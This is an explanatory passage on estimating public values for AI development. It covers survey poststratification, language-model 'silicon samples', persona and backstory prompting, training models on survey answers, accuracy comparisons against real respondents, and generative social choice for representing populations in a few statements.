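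Those political attributes also help distinguish changes in opinion from changes in who responds to polls. In further work on the Xbox data, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted for party affiliation and found that much of the movement in the polls came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans responded, and little from people changing their minds. Adjusting for age and sex alone would not have revealed this.

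### What the census leaves out

The Xbox researchers took their weights from 2008 exit polls because the usual government survey doesn't record party affiliation. According to *Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026), this problem is common because censuses rarely record the strongest predictors of opinion, and privacy rules often prevent statistical agencies from publishing how many people in a small area have each combination of the attributes they do record.

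Suppose a census table shows that 40% of a town's adults are graduates and 20% are over 65, but not how many are both. Older graduates could make up 0% to 20% of adults. Suppose a survey model estimates support for the rule at 60% among younger graduates, 40% among younger non-graduates, 50% among older graduates and 20% among older non-graduates. Overall support must then be between 44% and 46%. Analysts often assume that age and education are unrelated, which gives a single figure of 44.8%, but the data don't justify that precision.

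Marbach proposes reporting the whole range, which a computer can find by searching all the combinations consistent with the published tables. For the Swiss referendums in the paper, the ranges were narrow enough to distinguish areas of higher and lower support. In the town above, the range is narrow because education makes a broadly similar difference at both ages. If it made exactly the same difference, the missing table would not affect the estimate.

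### Groups and individuals

An accurate estimate of a group's views can still be a poor predictor of what its individual members think. In the age-group example, the best guess is that people under 35 support the rule and everyone else opposes it. This is right for 60% of the young, 55% of the middle group and 70% of the old, or 59.5% of people overall. Guessing that everyone opposes the rule would be right 53.5% of the time. Knowing a person's age improves accuracy by only six percentage points, even though support among the young is twice as high as among the old.

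The guesses also underestimate public support for the rule. They count everyone under 35 as a supporter and nobody else, which gives 30% instead of 46.5%. The group percentages gave the right total because they included the disagreement within each group, which is lost when everyone is assigned their group's majority view.

More information about a person improves predictions, but often only slightly. *Parsimonious Data* (2017) used 19 features, including demographic attributes, political values and opinions on current issues, to predict which of nine parties Danish voters would choose. Its predictions were correct 35.8% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Predictions of whether they would vote left or right were correct 80.1% of the time.

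In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) tried to predict how 14,000 people from 28 European countries would answer 15 attitude questions, using profiles that included each person's country and personal values. The profiles explained 19% of the variation in answers. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because people don't answer consistently, but much of it is probably real disagreement between people with similar profiles.

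The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups. In its strict form, the analyst has only totals for whole areas. Suppose 10% of adults in Town A and 40% in Town B are over 65, and support for the rule is 39% in A and 48% in B. An analyst who concluded that older people are more likely to favour the rule could be wrong, because the totals would be the same if support were 30% among older people in both towns, and 40% in A and 60% in B among younger people. Older people would then be less supportive than younger people in each town, and total support would be higher in B only because its younger people were more supportive than those in A.

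A survey that records each person's age and opinion together avoids that mistake, but it doesn't justify treating a 70-year-old as an opponent of the rule because 70% of her age group oppose it. A developer who wants one default for everyone needs only the group estimates. But in this example, an assistant that inferred each user's age and answered according to the typical views of that age group would misjudge two users in five.

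### Language models as survey respondents

MRP needs a survey on the question at issue, or one close to it. Language models seem to offer a way around this requirement, because they have learned from vast amounts of text in which people express opinions. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the method that most later work builds on. For each of thousands of participants in American surveys, they turned recorded attributes, such as race, age, party and church attendance, into a short first-person description. OpenAI's GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how that person had voted. Argyle and colleagues called the simulated respondents a "silicon sample".

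The calculation has the same form as poststratification:

P(vote) = sum over descriptions of P(description) × P(vote given the description)

The survey determines how common each description is, which corrects for the unrepresentative mix of people who write online. The language model estimates how people who fit each description would answer. In multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), that estimate comes from people who answered the question, so its random error shrinks as more people answer, whereas asking a language model to simulate another 10,000 people adds no new evidence about the public.

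Argyle and colleagues had the advantage of studying American elections, about which much has been written. GPT-3's estimates of the Republican share came within about 6 percentage points of the survey's in three elections. The researchers aimed to reproduce the pattern of answers across a group and did not expect each simulated person to match the real one.

In demographic prompting, researchers tell a model a person's attributes and ask it to answer as that person would. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do this. For someone in the American South, researchers can present the region as the answer to an earlier survey question, write a first-person statement that the person lives there, or tell the model to answer as if it lived there.

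Such choices can affect the result. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compared 252 ways of building a silicon sample and found that equally defensible ones could lead to different conclusions about how well the sample matched real people. A new question has no answers from real people to check against, so a developer could pick the version whose results it preferred, perhaps without noticing.

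*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to avoid stating attributes outright in a prompt. Text that mentions someone's ethnicity is often about ethnicity, so the model may write like an article on the subject instead of like a member of the group. And a model trained to please its users may give the group's most common view. That would repeat the error in the age-group example, where assigning everyone their group's majority view turned 46.5% support into 30%. Suchecki and Florès found something similar in two recent models, whose answers varied with the profile two to three times as much as real people's did.

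Researchers can also skip the simulated people and ask the model what share of the population would choose each answer. In one comparison, *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) found about half as much error with this approach as with simulated respondents. A silicon sample can therefore match the national figures without simulating believable individuals, because the model may already contain those figures.

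### Life stories and profiles

One response has been to give the model more than a list of attributes. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) used invented life stories:

1. A language model answers the request "Tell me about yourself" thousands of times. In one story, a man in his sixties recalls going to school hungry while his mother spent grocery money on roses.
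2. For each story, the model answers questions about the narrator's age, income and so on several times, which gives a probability for each attribute.
3. The researchers match the stories to real survey participants. If a story's narrator has a 90% chance of being a woman, an 80% chance of being over 65 and a 50% chance of having no degree, its match with an older woman without a degree scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The program looks for the set of matches with the highest total.
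4. The model reads each chosen story and then answers the survey.

They used models that had not yet been trained as helpful assistants, because trained assistants gave short, evasive stories and unrealistically positive answers. *Anamnesis* (2026) has since turned the method into a public platform, with longer stories based on questions from a real interview project.

A story like this can make a simulated person more distinctive, but the man who remembers the roses is invented, and his opinions about euthanasia are whatever the model predicts for someone who would tell that story. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) starts from a real person's answers to the World Values Survey instead. A language model playing 14 specialist sociologists summarises the person's answers about religion, security, ethics and other subjects, and a second prompt uses the combined summary to simulate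 that person. This method is better grounded in evidence, but it works only for people who have already answered a long questionnaire.

### Training on survey answers

Another response is to train the model on surveys. Suh and colleagues collected 3,362 questions from two long-running American surveys, along with the percentage of each of 22 groups that chose each answer. They then trained language models to reproduce those percentages. The training minimises an error called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

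error = sum over answers of (people's share × log(people's share / model's share))

If 60% of a group agrees with a statement and 40% disagrees, a model that predicts 60% and 40% has an error of zero. A prediction of 90% and 10% has an error of 0.31, and the error grows without limit as the predicted share for the minority's answer approaches zero. Training the model to reduce this error teaches it to preserve disagreement within a group, which demographic prompting alone often fails to do. The trained models also improved on topics and groups absent from the training data.

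In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) trained a model on individuals' answers to the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. The model represents each person, question and year as a list of numbers, and learns which combinations tend to go with agreement. The researchers can then estimate how a participant would have answered a question left out of that year's survey, such as one about same-sex marriage.

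Researchers can also use simulated answers in MRP. Kim found that adding them to the multilevel model as a predictor, with their weight determined by real answers, improved estimates for groups missing from the sample in some conditions. When they were used as a fixed starting estimate for each missing group, the final estimates were the same as the simulated answers, because there were no real answers from those groups to correct them.

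### From an estimate to a model's behaviour

A developer can use such estimates in place of human raters. Suppose reply A gives a verdict on euthanasia, reply B does not, and an estimate puts support for B at 46.5%. The developer could generate 1,000 simulated comparisons, 465 of which favour B, and add them to its preference data. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model should learn to score A 0.14 points higher than B (ln(0.535/0.465)). But if each simulated person takes their age group's majority view, only 300 comparisons will favour B and the gap will be 0.85 points. The reward model would then strongly favour A even though the public is almost evenly divided.

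A language model supplied much of the content of *PERSONA*, a public dataset built around 1,586 imaginary Americans (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024). Their demographic attributes came from census records. The researchers drew core values from a list they had written themselves and assigned personality traits at random, using published probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 filled in much of the rest. GPT-4 then answered a question and rewrote its answer to suit the imaginary person, and the dataset recorded the rewritten answer as the one that person preferred. When GPT-4 played the person and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time, which mainly shows that GPT-4 is consistent with itself. *PERSONA* offers the 317,200 resulting pairs as a test bed for training methods. That is a reasonable use, but the pairs are not evidence of what Americans value.

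For *PLURAL* (2026), Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues selected 100 participants in each of 20 countries from a large international values survey and kept only the questions about what people ought to do. They used language models to turn each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with a reply that fits the answers and a plausible reply that doesn't. This produced about 500,000 comparisons. In tests against countries' scores on a separate measure of culture, training on these comparisons reduced a model's error by up to 27.7% compared with the alternatives they tried.

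The survey never asked anyone to judge an AI's reply. *PLURAL* treats the values people hold as the values they want an assistant to promote, but these can differ. A man who told an interviewer that family matters more to him than work might not want an assistant to urge a stranger to turn down a promotion. In the 2023 exercise with Anthropic, the public's principles produced a model that agreed with the public's political opinions less often.

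*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) uses census data more cautiously. It draws on 1,000 census-based profiles to give simulated users realistic jobs, homes and routines, but does not treat those attributes as evidence of their preferences. Other developers may prefer to steer the model as it answers rather than change its training. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) use a person's or group's writing to estimate how strongly they hold each of a set of values, then instruct the model to express those values at that strength.

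An estimate can also inform a specification. Staff might draft a rule, estimate support for it in each group and adopt it if it passes a threshold they set in advance. In the age-group example, the rule against verdicts would pass a simple majority test on the raw figure of 51% but fail on the corrected 46.5%. When the result is this close, an error of a few points in one group could decide what millions of users read, so asking more people would be safer. The method is more useful for finding rules with overwhelming support, or overwhelming opposition, in every group.

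### What has to be true

All these methods assume that the relation between attributes and values is stable. Suppose the low support among people over 65 reflects their generation rather than their age. If today's middle-aged people keep their current views as they grow older, support in the oldest group will rise from 30% towards 45%. An analyst who combined a new census with the old survey would miss the change. Kim and Lee let the relation vary from year to year for this reason, but that requires surveys in each period. Opinions on AI may shift faster than most, because people's experience of it is changing quickly.

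The methods also rely on new questions being similar to old ones. Kim and Lee's model predicted answers well for years when a question had been left out of the survey, but only modestly well for questions that had never been included. Surveys have long included questions about whether doctors should be allowed to help patients die, but far fewer have covered what a chatbot should tell a frightened person who brings it up. Someone who firmly opposes euthanasia may still want the chatbot to explain the law.

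Finally, the estimates depend on people having answered past surveys honestly. People tend to give interviewers answers that make them look good, and Anthis and colleagues point out that the data used to improve simulations usually contain this bias. If 10% of people over 65 supported the rule but told interviewers they opposed it, the national estimate would be 2 points too low. If this happened in every age group, the estimate would be 10 points too low, and the census would not reveal the error.

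## How accurate inferred values are

Someone has to compare inferred preferences with people's actual answers before a developer relies on them. Researchers make this comparison for three targets: a population's average, the distribution of answers within a group, and one person's answer. A method can succeed at one and fail at another. In the age-group example, assigning everyone their group's majority view gave the best guess for individuals but distorted the national total. Conversely, if 60% of people oppose a rule, a model that randomly labels 60% of people as opponents gets the national figure exactly right, but only 52% of individual answers.

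Scores also mean little without a baseline, a simple guess that the model should beat. Common baselines are the most popular answer for predicting a person and the national result for predicting a group. Both come from surveys of real people, so a model that only matches them may still be useful where nobody has done a survey.

### Population averages

Language models are most accurate on national figures that pollsters measure often. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), Argyle and colleagues reported correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 for American voters simulated with GPT-3. The descriptions they gave GPT-3 included each voter's party, which by itself predicts how most Americans vote.

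In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested a system called THESEUS on a wider range of questions. Its estimates came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, its error reached 12.8 points. In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, they found that upgrading to GPT-5 and adding data on turnout and attitudes did not reliably improve accuracy. One estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 points. Verasight, the polling firm that published both reports, has an interest in the result because it surveys real people. But it is plausible that the system is more accurate on prominent questions, because a model's training data probably includes hundreds of reports of presidential approval ratings, which can partly supply its answers.

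Accuracy also varies by country. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared several models with the World Values Survey, using 144 opinion questions from 66 countries. Each model gave a percentage for every possible answer. The score was

alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance / (number of options − 1))

where the distance is how many steps along the answer scale the average response would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the real one. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86. On a question with four options, that is a distance of about 0.4 steps.

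At first the prompts named no country, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States but only 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. For most countries, the average of all countries' real answers was closer to the country's own answers than the model's answers were.

Models scored higher when they were told which country to represent, and when they were asked in that country's language. For China, either change alone raised the average score across models from 0.81 to about 0.84, and both together raised it to 0.86. Adding the real Chinese results for five other questions raised it to 0.88. An earlier test of Claude in Russian, Chinese and Turkish found no benefit from translation, so the effect may depend on the model or on how researchers measure its opinions.

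The accuracy of simulated national averages may come mostly from telling the model which country the respondents live in. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, gave two small open models the profiles of people in 30 European countries. When the profiles contained only sex, age and birth year, the simulated national averages were unrelated to the real ones, with a median correlation of −0.03 over 42 questions. Adding the country's name raised this to 0.52, and adding further details did not consistently improve it. Averaging the real survey results of neighbouring countries estimated each country's average more accurately than any version of the simulation.

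Wang also found that the models ranked countries backwards on some questions when the prompt gave the answer scale only as numbers. Describing the ends of the scale in words fixed this. A developer without real answers for comparison could not have noticed the error.

### Distributions within groups

Much of the research on groups uses OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions and answers. Santurkar and colleagues introduced it in their 2023 paper *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* According to Wang, they found that models trained on human feedback came closest to the views of wealthier, educated and liberal Americans.

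Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used the same data to test seven reward models, which score replies in RLHF. These came closest to Americans from the South with less formal education, so the direction of the bias differs between kinds of model. Yang then tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups by demographic prompting. The effects were small, and most models matched the groups better without steering. If this holds for newer reward models, a developer can't make one reflect older people's views just by mentioning their age in the prompt.

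*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) reports a similar result for Mistral-7B, a small language model. Replacing the whole demographic identity in a prompt moved the model's predictions towards the new group's real answers by less than 2% of their total error. On one question, Americans aged 18 to 29 and those aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, but the model's predictions for them differed by only 1.7. In a version trained to follow instructions, the shift was 3.9% of the error.

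The model's internal state contained information about the groups that barely affected its answers. In some components of the network, the distances between groups correlated with real differences of opinion at up to 0.63. Robbani could therefore get better estimates by reading the model's internal state than by asking it questions. For groups defined by age and party, the average error was 0.300 for the model's own answers, 0.211 for the estimates from its internal state, and 0.133 for an estimate that ignored the group and averaged other groups' real answers to the same question. A small survey of other groups could therefore have predicted a group's opinions better than the model did.

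Other models respond more to identity, but their population estimates can improve even when they are given the wrong person's profile. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) tested 14 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, on surveys of Americans. Each model received eight of a person's earlier answers and a demographic profile, which was the person's own, another participant's, a census record or an invented persona. For the eleven open models, most of the improvement in population estimates remained when the profile described somebody else. Comparisons between groups improved only when the profile was the person's own.

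Even that improvement came mostly from the label. When models were given another participant's profile, more of the group differences appeared if the researchers sorted the answers by the group named in the prompt instead of the person's real group. If the profile wrongly called a Democrat a Republican, the model tended to answer like a Republican, even though it had seen eight of the Democrat's real answers. People who sell or use simulated panels often check them by looking for well-known differences between groups, and a model that mainly follows labels can pass that check.

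The most accurate predictions for groups come from models trained on survey data and from the strongest general-purpose models. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) trained an open model on more than 12 million published results for groups in about 40 European countries. The model starts from the national result for a question and predicts how a group will differ from it. For 382 real differences, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 were right 79% to 83% of the time, and a statistical model that used only each group's usual difference from the national result was right 77% of the time. The difference between Imam's model and Claude could be due to chance. On questions with new wording, Claude did better, misplacing 3.3 to 3.7% of its predicted answers compared with 4.7% for Imam's model.

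These are good results, but every method in the comparison began with the real national answer to the same question, which was already close to most groups' answers. On 278 questions held back from training, using the national answer unchanged misplaced 5.6% of a group's answers on average, and Imam's model reduced this to 4.5%. On surveys carried out after the base model's release, Imam's model did worse than simply assuming that each group still differed from the national figure by the last published amount. Imam's company sells a product based on the model and has not disclosed its data sources, so others can't repeat the test exactly.

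A developer could use such a model to extend a national survey to groups too small to survey well. This would combine language models with traditional opinion research, an approach Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) consider more promising than replacing that research.

### One person's answers

Demographic attributes help less in predicting individuals. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small open models on data from 5,775 members of Debate.org, a website where people took sides on propositions such as "Euthanasia should be legal". The models tried to predict each person's later positions. Their scores are in macro F1, which gives equal weight to predicting agreement and predicting disagreement, and on which guessing scores about 50%. The models averaged 50.5% with no information about the person, 56.0% with demographics, 56.5%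 with the person's earlier positions and 57.8% with both.

The demographic profiles included political and religious ideology, so a profile built from a census would probably have done worse. The demographic profiles helped most with politics and religion. People's earlier positions were more useful for subjects such as sport and entertainment, where tastes have less to do with the groups people belong to.

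Judging whether a text is toxic or polite resembles rating an AI's replies more than answering a survey does. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) gave five small open models such tasks and compared their answers with those of people whose demographic attributes were recorded. They tried every combination of attributes in the prompt. Agreement usually peaked with one to three attributes and fell when the prompt included all of them.

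Mistral's agreement with people on toxicity rose from 0.276 without attributes to 0.323 with two, LGBTQ status and political affiliation, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no attributes. Adding race alone cut a Llama model's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252. Eight attributes can form 255 combinations, so the best one may have scored highest partly by luck, and a developer without human ratings would not know which to choose.

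More personal information makes a much bigger difference. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues built an AI interviewer that talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants also completed surveys and repeated them two weeks later. The researchers then had models predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The table gives the latest results, all from Claude Opus 5.5 except those labelled as coming from a fine-tuned model.

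| Basis of the prediction | Answers right (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35 |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3 |
| Short self-description | 59.7 |
| Demographics | 60.4 |
| Demographics, fine-tuned open model | 62.2 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3 |
| Interview | 69.4 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned open model | 75.2 |
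| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5 |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone was about 20 points less accurate than people were at repeating their own answers. Using demographics closed only about 5% of that gap, even with a very capable model, while using the interview and survey together closed two-thirds. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap further, but it required other participants' answers to the same questions.

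Researchers often report a normalised score instead, which is the model's accuracy divided by people's own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the normalised scores from the first version of this study as 0.74 for demographics and 0.86 for interviews and surveys combined. A score of 0.74 is less impressive than it may sound, because giving everyone the most common answer would score about 0.75 in the latest results.

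Interviews work partly because people answer many of the test questions without being asked them. Park and colleagues estimate that the transcripts contained the answer to about one question in ten and evidence for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Accuracy fell by only about two points when they deleted 80% of each transcript. However, neither interviews nor surveys improved predictions of what people did in economic games with real money. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice was about as accurate as using any of the prompts.

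*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found much less benefit from personal data. Its simulations of individuals scored 0.748 with rich data about each person, 0.746 with demographics alone and 0.629 with random answers. The study covered 164 outcomes, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. The difference from Park and colleagues' results may be due partly to the older models and partly to the questions. Park and colleagues mostly predicted survey answers from what people had said on related subjects, whereas the outcomes in this study were less closely related to the data about each person.

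Wang and colleagues based their profiling method, ExpertIVS, on the World Values Survey. Its simulated people gave the right kind of answer 91% of the time when their profiles covered the topic, but 57% of the time when the researchers left the topic out. When the researchers also removed demographics, this fell to 55%. A long questionnaire about family, religion and politics may therefore be of little help in predicting how someone wants a chatbot to behave.

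### Too little variety and too much stereotype

Simulated people also tend to be more alike than real people, and each one's opinions are too consistent with one another. Park and colleagues measured several such distortions.

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to real participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
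| Average correlation between an answer and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The first row means that a population simulated from demographics has too few people with strong or unusual views. The last row means that its members follow their political side far more closely than real people do. For example, it would probably contain too few conservatives who support assisted dying and too few liberals who fear it. A developer might then conclude that an assistant has to satisfy two consistent camps, and overlook people whose reasons fit neither. Interviews and surveys removed about half of each distortion.

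A simulated person's answers can also be closer to the model's default answers than to the real person's. When Park and colleagues gave the model only demographic data, its answers matched those it gave with no personal information 75% of the time, and the real person's 61% of the time. With the interview and survey, they matched the default answers 64% of the time and the real person's 73% of the time.

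Studies disagree about whether models make groups too similar or too different. Wang, Shan and Ku found that groups came out too similar overall. Their models preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. But Suchecki and Florès found that two recent models exaggerated the differences between profiles. Both errors could have the same cause. A model that relies on what is commonly associated with a group may exaggerate the differences people often write about, such as those between political parties, and miss the ones they seldom mention. In that case, a developer couldn't correct the estimates just by scaling every difference up or down.

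### Minorities and poorly surveyed countries

An accurate national figure can hide a large error about a small group. If a model is wrong by 30 percentage points about a group that makes up 2% of the population, the error shifts the national estimate by only 0.6 points. Finding the error requires checking the group separately, but an ordinary survey of 1,000 people includes only about 20 of its members, too few for a precise estimate.

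Wang, Shan and Ku found that their models flattened differences most for religious affiliation and ethnic origin. In Robbani's study, the model's internal representation was weakest for groups defined by race and religion together, and it changed with the wording of the prompt. In the part of the network that represented these groups best, the representation's correlation with real differences of opinion was 0.45 with one wording and 0.16 with another.

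Better information about each person can reduce some of the differences in accuracy between groups. When the model in Park and colleagues' study had only demographics, its accuracy was 7.9 points higher for the best-predicted political group than for the worst-predicted one. With interviews and surveys, the gap fell to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in people's own consistency. Gaps by education and income also shrank, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

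Accuracy varies between countries, but it does not simply follow wealth. When ExpertIVS predicted answers on a topic missing from the profile, it was right 68% of the time for people in Britain, 58% in Egypt, 55% in Japan and 49% in Kenya. The study included only 40 people per country, so small differences may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that models were trained on too little text about the politics and culture of the countries they match worst. Their Chinese example showed that real survey results can partly make up for this. But simulation is most tempting where surveys are scarce, which is also where developers have the least data to improve or check the estimates.

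### Questions about AI and considered opinions

Nearly all these tests used questions that surveys have asked for years, and few were about how an AI system should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes a test that comes closer to what developers need. It uses answers from the Global Dialogues, the project's international consultations about AI. A model receives a group's profile, such as young women in American cities, and the group's real answers to some related questions, such as how acceptable it is to form an emotional bond with a pet or a fictional character. It then predicts the distribution of the group's answers about bonding with a chatbot, and the test compares the prediction with the group's actual answers.

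The project announced the framework as a pilot and gave no results. When results appear, the most useful comparison will be with other groups' real answers to the same question. In Robbani's study, that baseline was more accurate than every estimate. If a model is no more accurate than the baseline, it would add nothing to a survey of the people who are easiest to reach.

Until then, the errors on unfamiliar questions in other subjects are the best guide. The worst error in Verasight's test of THESEUS was 12.8 points. If a language model had produced the estimate of 46.5% support for a rule against giving verdicts on euthanasia, an error that large would mean true support could be as low as 34% or as high as 59%. Researchers are nevertheless starting to use simulated people to judge AI policy. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), for example, simulates how adults with different skills would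 evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. This could help officials find objections they had not considered, but only asking Canadians could show how many people share them.

Tests of whether models can predict considered opinions are even rarer. The simulation of South Korea's deliberative poll on nuclear reactors was one, and it failed. Wang and colleagues had eight ExpertIVS agents debate for 40 rounds, and two other language models scored how well each agent's statements fitted the survey answers of the person it represented. The average scores were 92 and 84 out of 100 on the two topics. But they did not compare the agents with real people after a debate. Agents also scored higher if they kept their original values, whereas real deliberation can change people's minds.

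Existing deliberative polls contain the data for a better test. A model could use each participant's first answers and the briefing to predict their second answers. It would have to do better than predicting no change. That would be difficult for a forum like Meta's on chatbots, because few opinions moved detectably and the model would have to identify those few in advance.

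## Extending deliberation to people who were not there

In a forum, a few hundred people can think carefully about a few dozen proposals. AI developers have far more questions than that, and most of the people their systems affect will never be invited. Several methods therefore combine the two approaches. They start with what people have said about an issue, sometimes after deliberating, and use language models to infer their views on new questions or the views of other people.

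### Learning from recorded deliberation

Jan Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, suggested training a language model to deliberate as mini-publics do. Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, set out four steps:

1. Developers collect questions that turn on values, such as how a chatbot should answer a controversial request.
2. People from varied backgrounds deliberate on these questions, using AI assistants to look up facts, and the developers record what they say and decide. Each person also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views.
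3. The developers train a model to imitate each participant, given that person's description.
4. When a new question arises, copies of the model with different descriptions deliberate on it, and a vote or a negotiated compromise turns their views into an answer.

A citizens' assembly could write a constitution, but it could not judge every comparison that developers use to train a model on that constitution. Leike wanted the simulation to judge those comparisons while people kept making the important decisions. He imagined a button beside each ChatGPT reply that users could press if they objected to it. This would start a simulated mini-public, and the user could read its debate or join in. If the mini-public disagreed with the reply, the conversation could go to human reviewers and then into training.

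A real panel might spend a weekend deciding whether an assistant should ever give a verdict on euthanasia. The simulation would handle the variations the panel had no time for, such as when the user is 17, a nurse, or writing a novel.

This only works if the written description includes whatever about a person would affect their answer to the new question. Leike preferred life experiences to demographic attributes because people in the same demographic group often hold a wide range of views. The new questions must also resemble the recorded ones, and he expected the model to do worse on unfamiliar questions and very unusual opinions. The people recorded in step 2 would have far more influence than anyone else. If none of them were disabled, the model could still play a disabled person, but it would have to rely on what it had learned from other text, including stereotypes.

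An ordinary vote tends to neglect small groups with strong views. Quadratic voting is an alternative that lets people spend more credits on the issues they care about most, with one vote on an issue costing 1 credit, two costing 4 and three costing 9. Real voters might secretly trade votes, but developers can prevent simulated voters from doing so. However, the strength of a simulated person's feelings is also a prediction, and an error could give a minority too much or too little weight.

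Leike considered three ways to check the model. One is to measure how well it predicts participants' exact words, but this would mostly reward it for copying their phrasing. Another is to ask participants to rate how well it represents them. The best and most expensive test would be to convene new mini-publics on new questions and see whether the simulation reaches similar decisions. He thought developers would have to keep repeating this test, basing the simulation on descriptions of real people who could also deliberate themselves.

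A fair test would need at least two fresh panels for each question, because real panels also differ from one another. If the public is evenly divided, two random panels of 150 people will differ by up to 11 percentage points about 95% of the time. A simulation that misses one panel's result by 9 points might therefore be as good a guide as a second panel. The failed simulation of South Korea's deliberative poll built its agents from survey records, so it did not test training on recorded discussions. More encouragingly, Low and colleagues report that Jarrett and colleagues (2025) defined a faithful representative as one that leads a group to the outcome the person would have reached by taking part, and showed that trained models can approximate this.

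### Representing many people in a few statements

Developers may want to know the main positions on an issue before they settle on an answer. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, describe a way to represent a population in a short list of statements. People first write about their views and rate a few examples. A language model then predicts how highly each person would rate any other statement, and writes new statements that a group might share. For n people and k statements, the procedure is:

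1. Find a statement and a group of n/k people for which the lowest rating in the group is as high as possible.
2. Add the statement to the list and set that group aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until the list has k statements.

With n = 100 people and k = 5 statements, each statement represents n/k = 20 people. The procedure guarantees *balanced justified representation*, which means there is no group of at least n/k people who all rate their assigned statements below some level θ but would all rate the same other statement at θ or higher.

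Suppose such a group existed. When the procedure first assigned one of the group's members to a statement, the whole group was still available, so it could have assigned n/k of them to the other statement, with a lowest rating of at least θ. The procedure always maximizes the lowest rating, so everyone assigned to the statement it chose, including that member, must have rated it at least θ. This contradicts the assumption that every member rated their assigned statement below θ.

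The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, whereas participants in a Polis conversation can vote only on statements that someone has submitted. But it ensures only that at least one member of a large group will be well represented, and it does not protect small groups at all. If 6 of 100 people fear that doctors would press them to consider euthanasia, a list of five statements can leave them out, because a group of six qualifies only when the list has at least 17 statements.

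The proof also assumes that the model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. A model can process only a limited number of people's views at once, and Fish and colleagues prove that in the worst case this limit makes the guarantee impractical for large populations. If opinions follow some pattern, as they usually do, random samples of people are enough, and the samples need not grow with the population.

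In August 2024, the researchers tried the method on abortion. One hundred Americans described their views, and the system, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, produced five statements. Three clearly favoured legal abortion, one clearly opposed it, and the fifth expressed discomfort but supported it in cases of special hardship. The model's predictions of ratings withheld from it had an average error of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6.

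A new sample of 100 Americans then rated the five statements, along with five that GPT-4o had written directly from the first group's answers. For each set of five, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible.

| Result among the new participants | Statements from the procedure | Statements written directly by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
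| Represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group who all preferred a statement from the other list, as defined above | 5 | 9 |

The last row would have to reach 20 to violate the guarantee, though the check covered only the ten statements in the survey. The ratings came from real people who had contributed nothing to the lists, so they are good evidence that a few statements can represent people who were not there. They are weaker evidence for the procedure itself, which did only slightly better than asking GPT-4o for five statements. The favourable matching raised the scores of both lists. People have also written a great deal about abortion, and a model may be worse at stating the main positions on a new question about chatbots.

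The researchers had tried such a question in a November 2023 pilot on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. An earlier version of *Generative Social Choice* reports that 93 of 100 new participants felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented. Four of the five statements called for privacy and user control, so people disagreed less than they do about abortion.

A developer could use a list of opposing statements as a checklist, though the list does not determine what the model should do. If the rule is to present the best case for each main view on euthanasia, a representative list shows which views a reply has to include.

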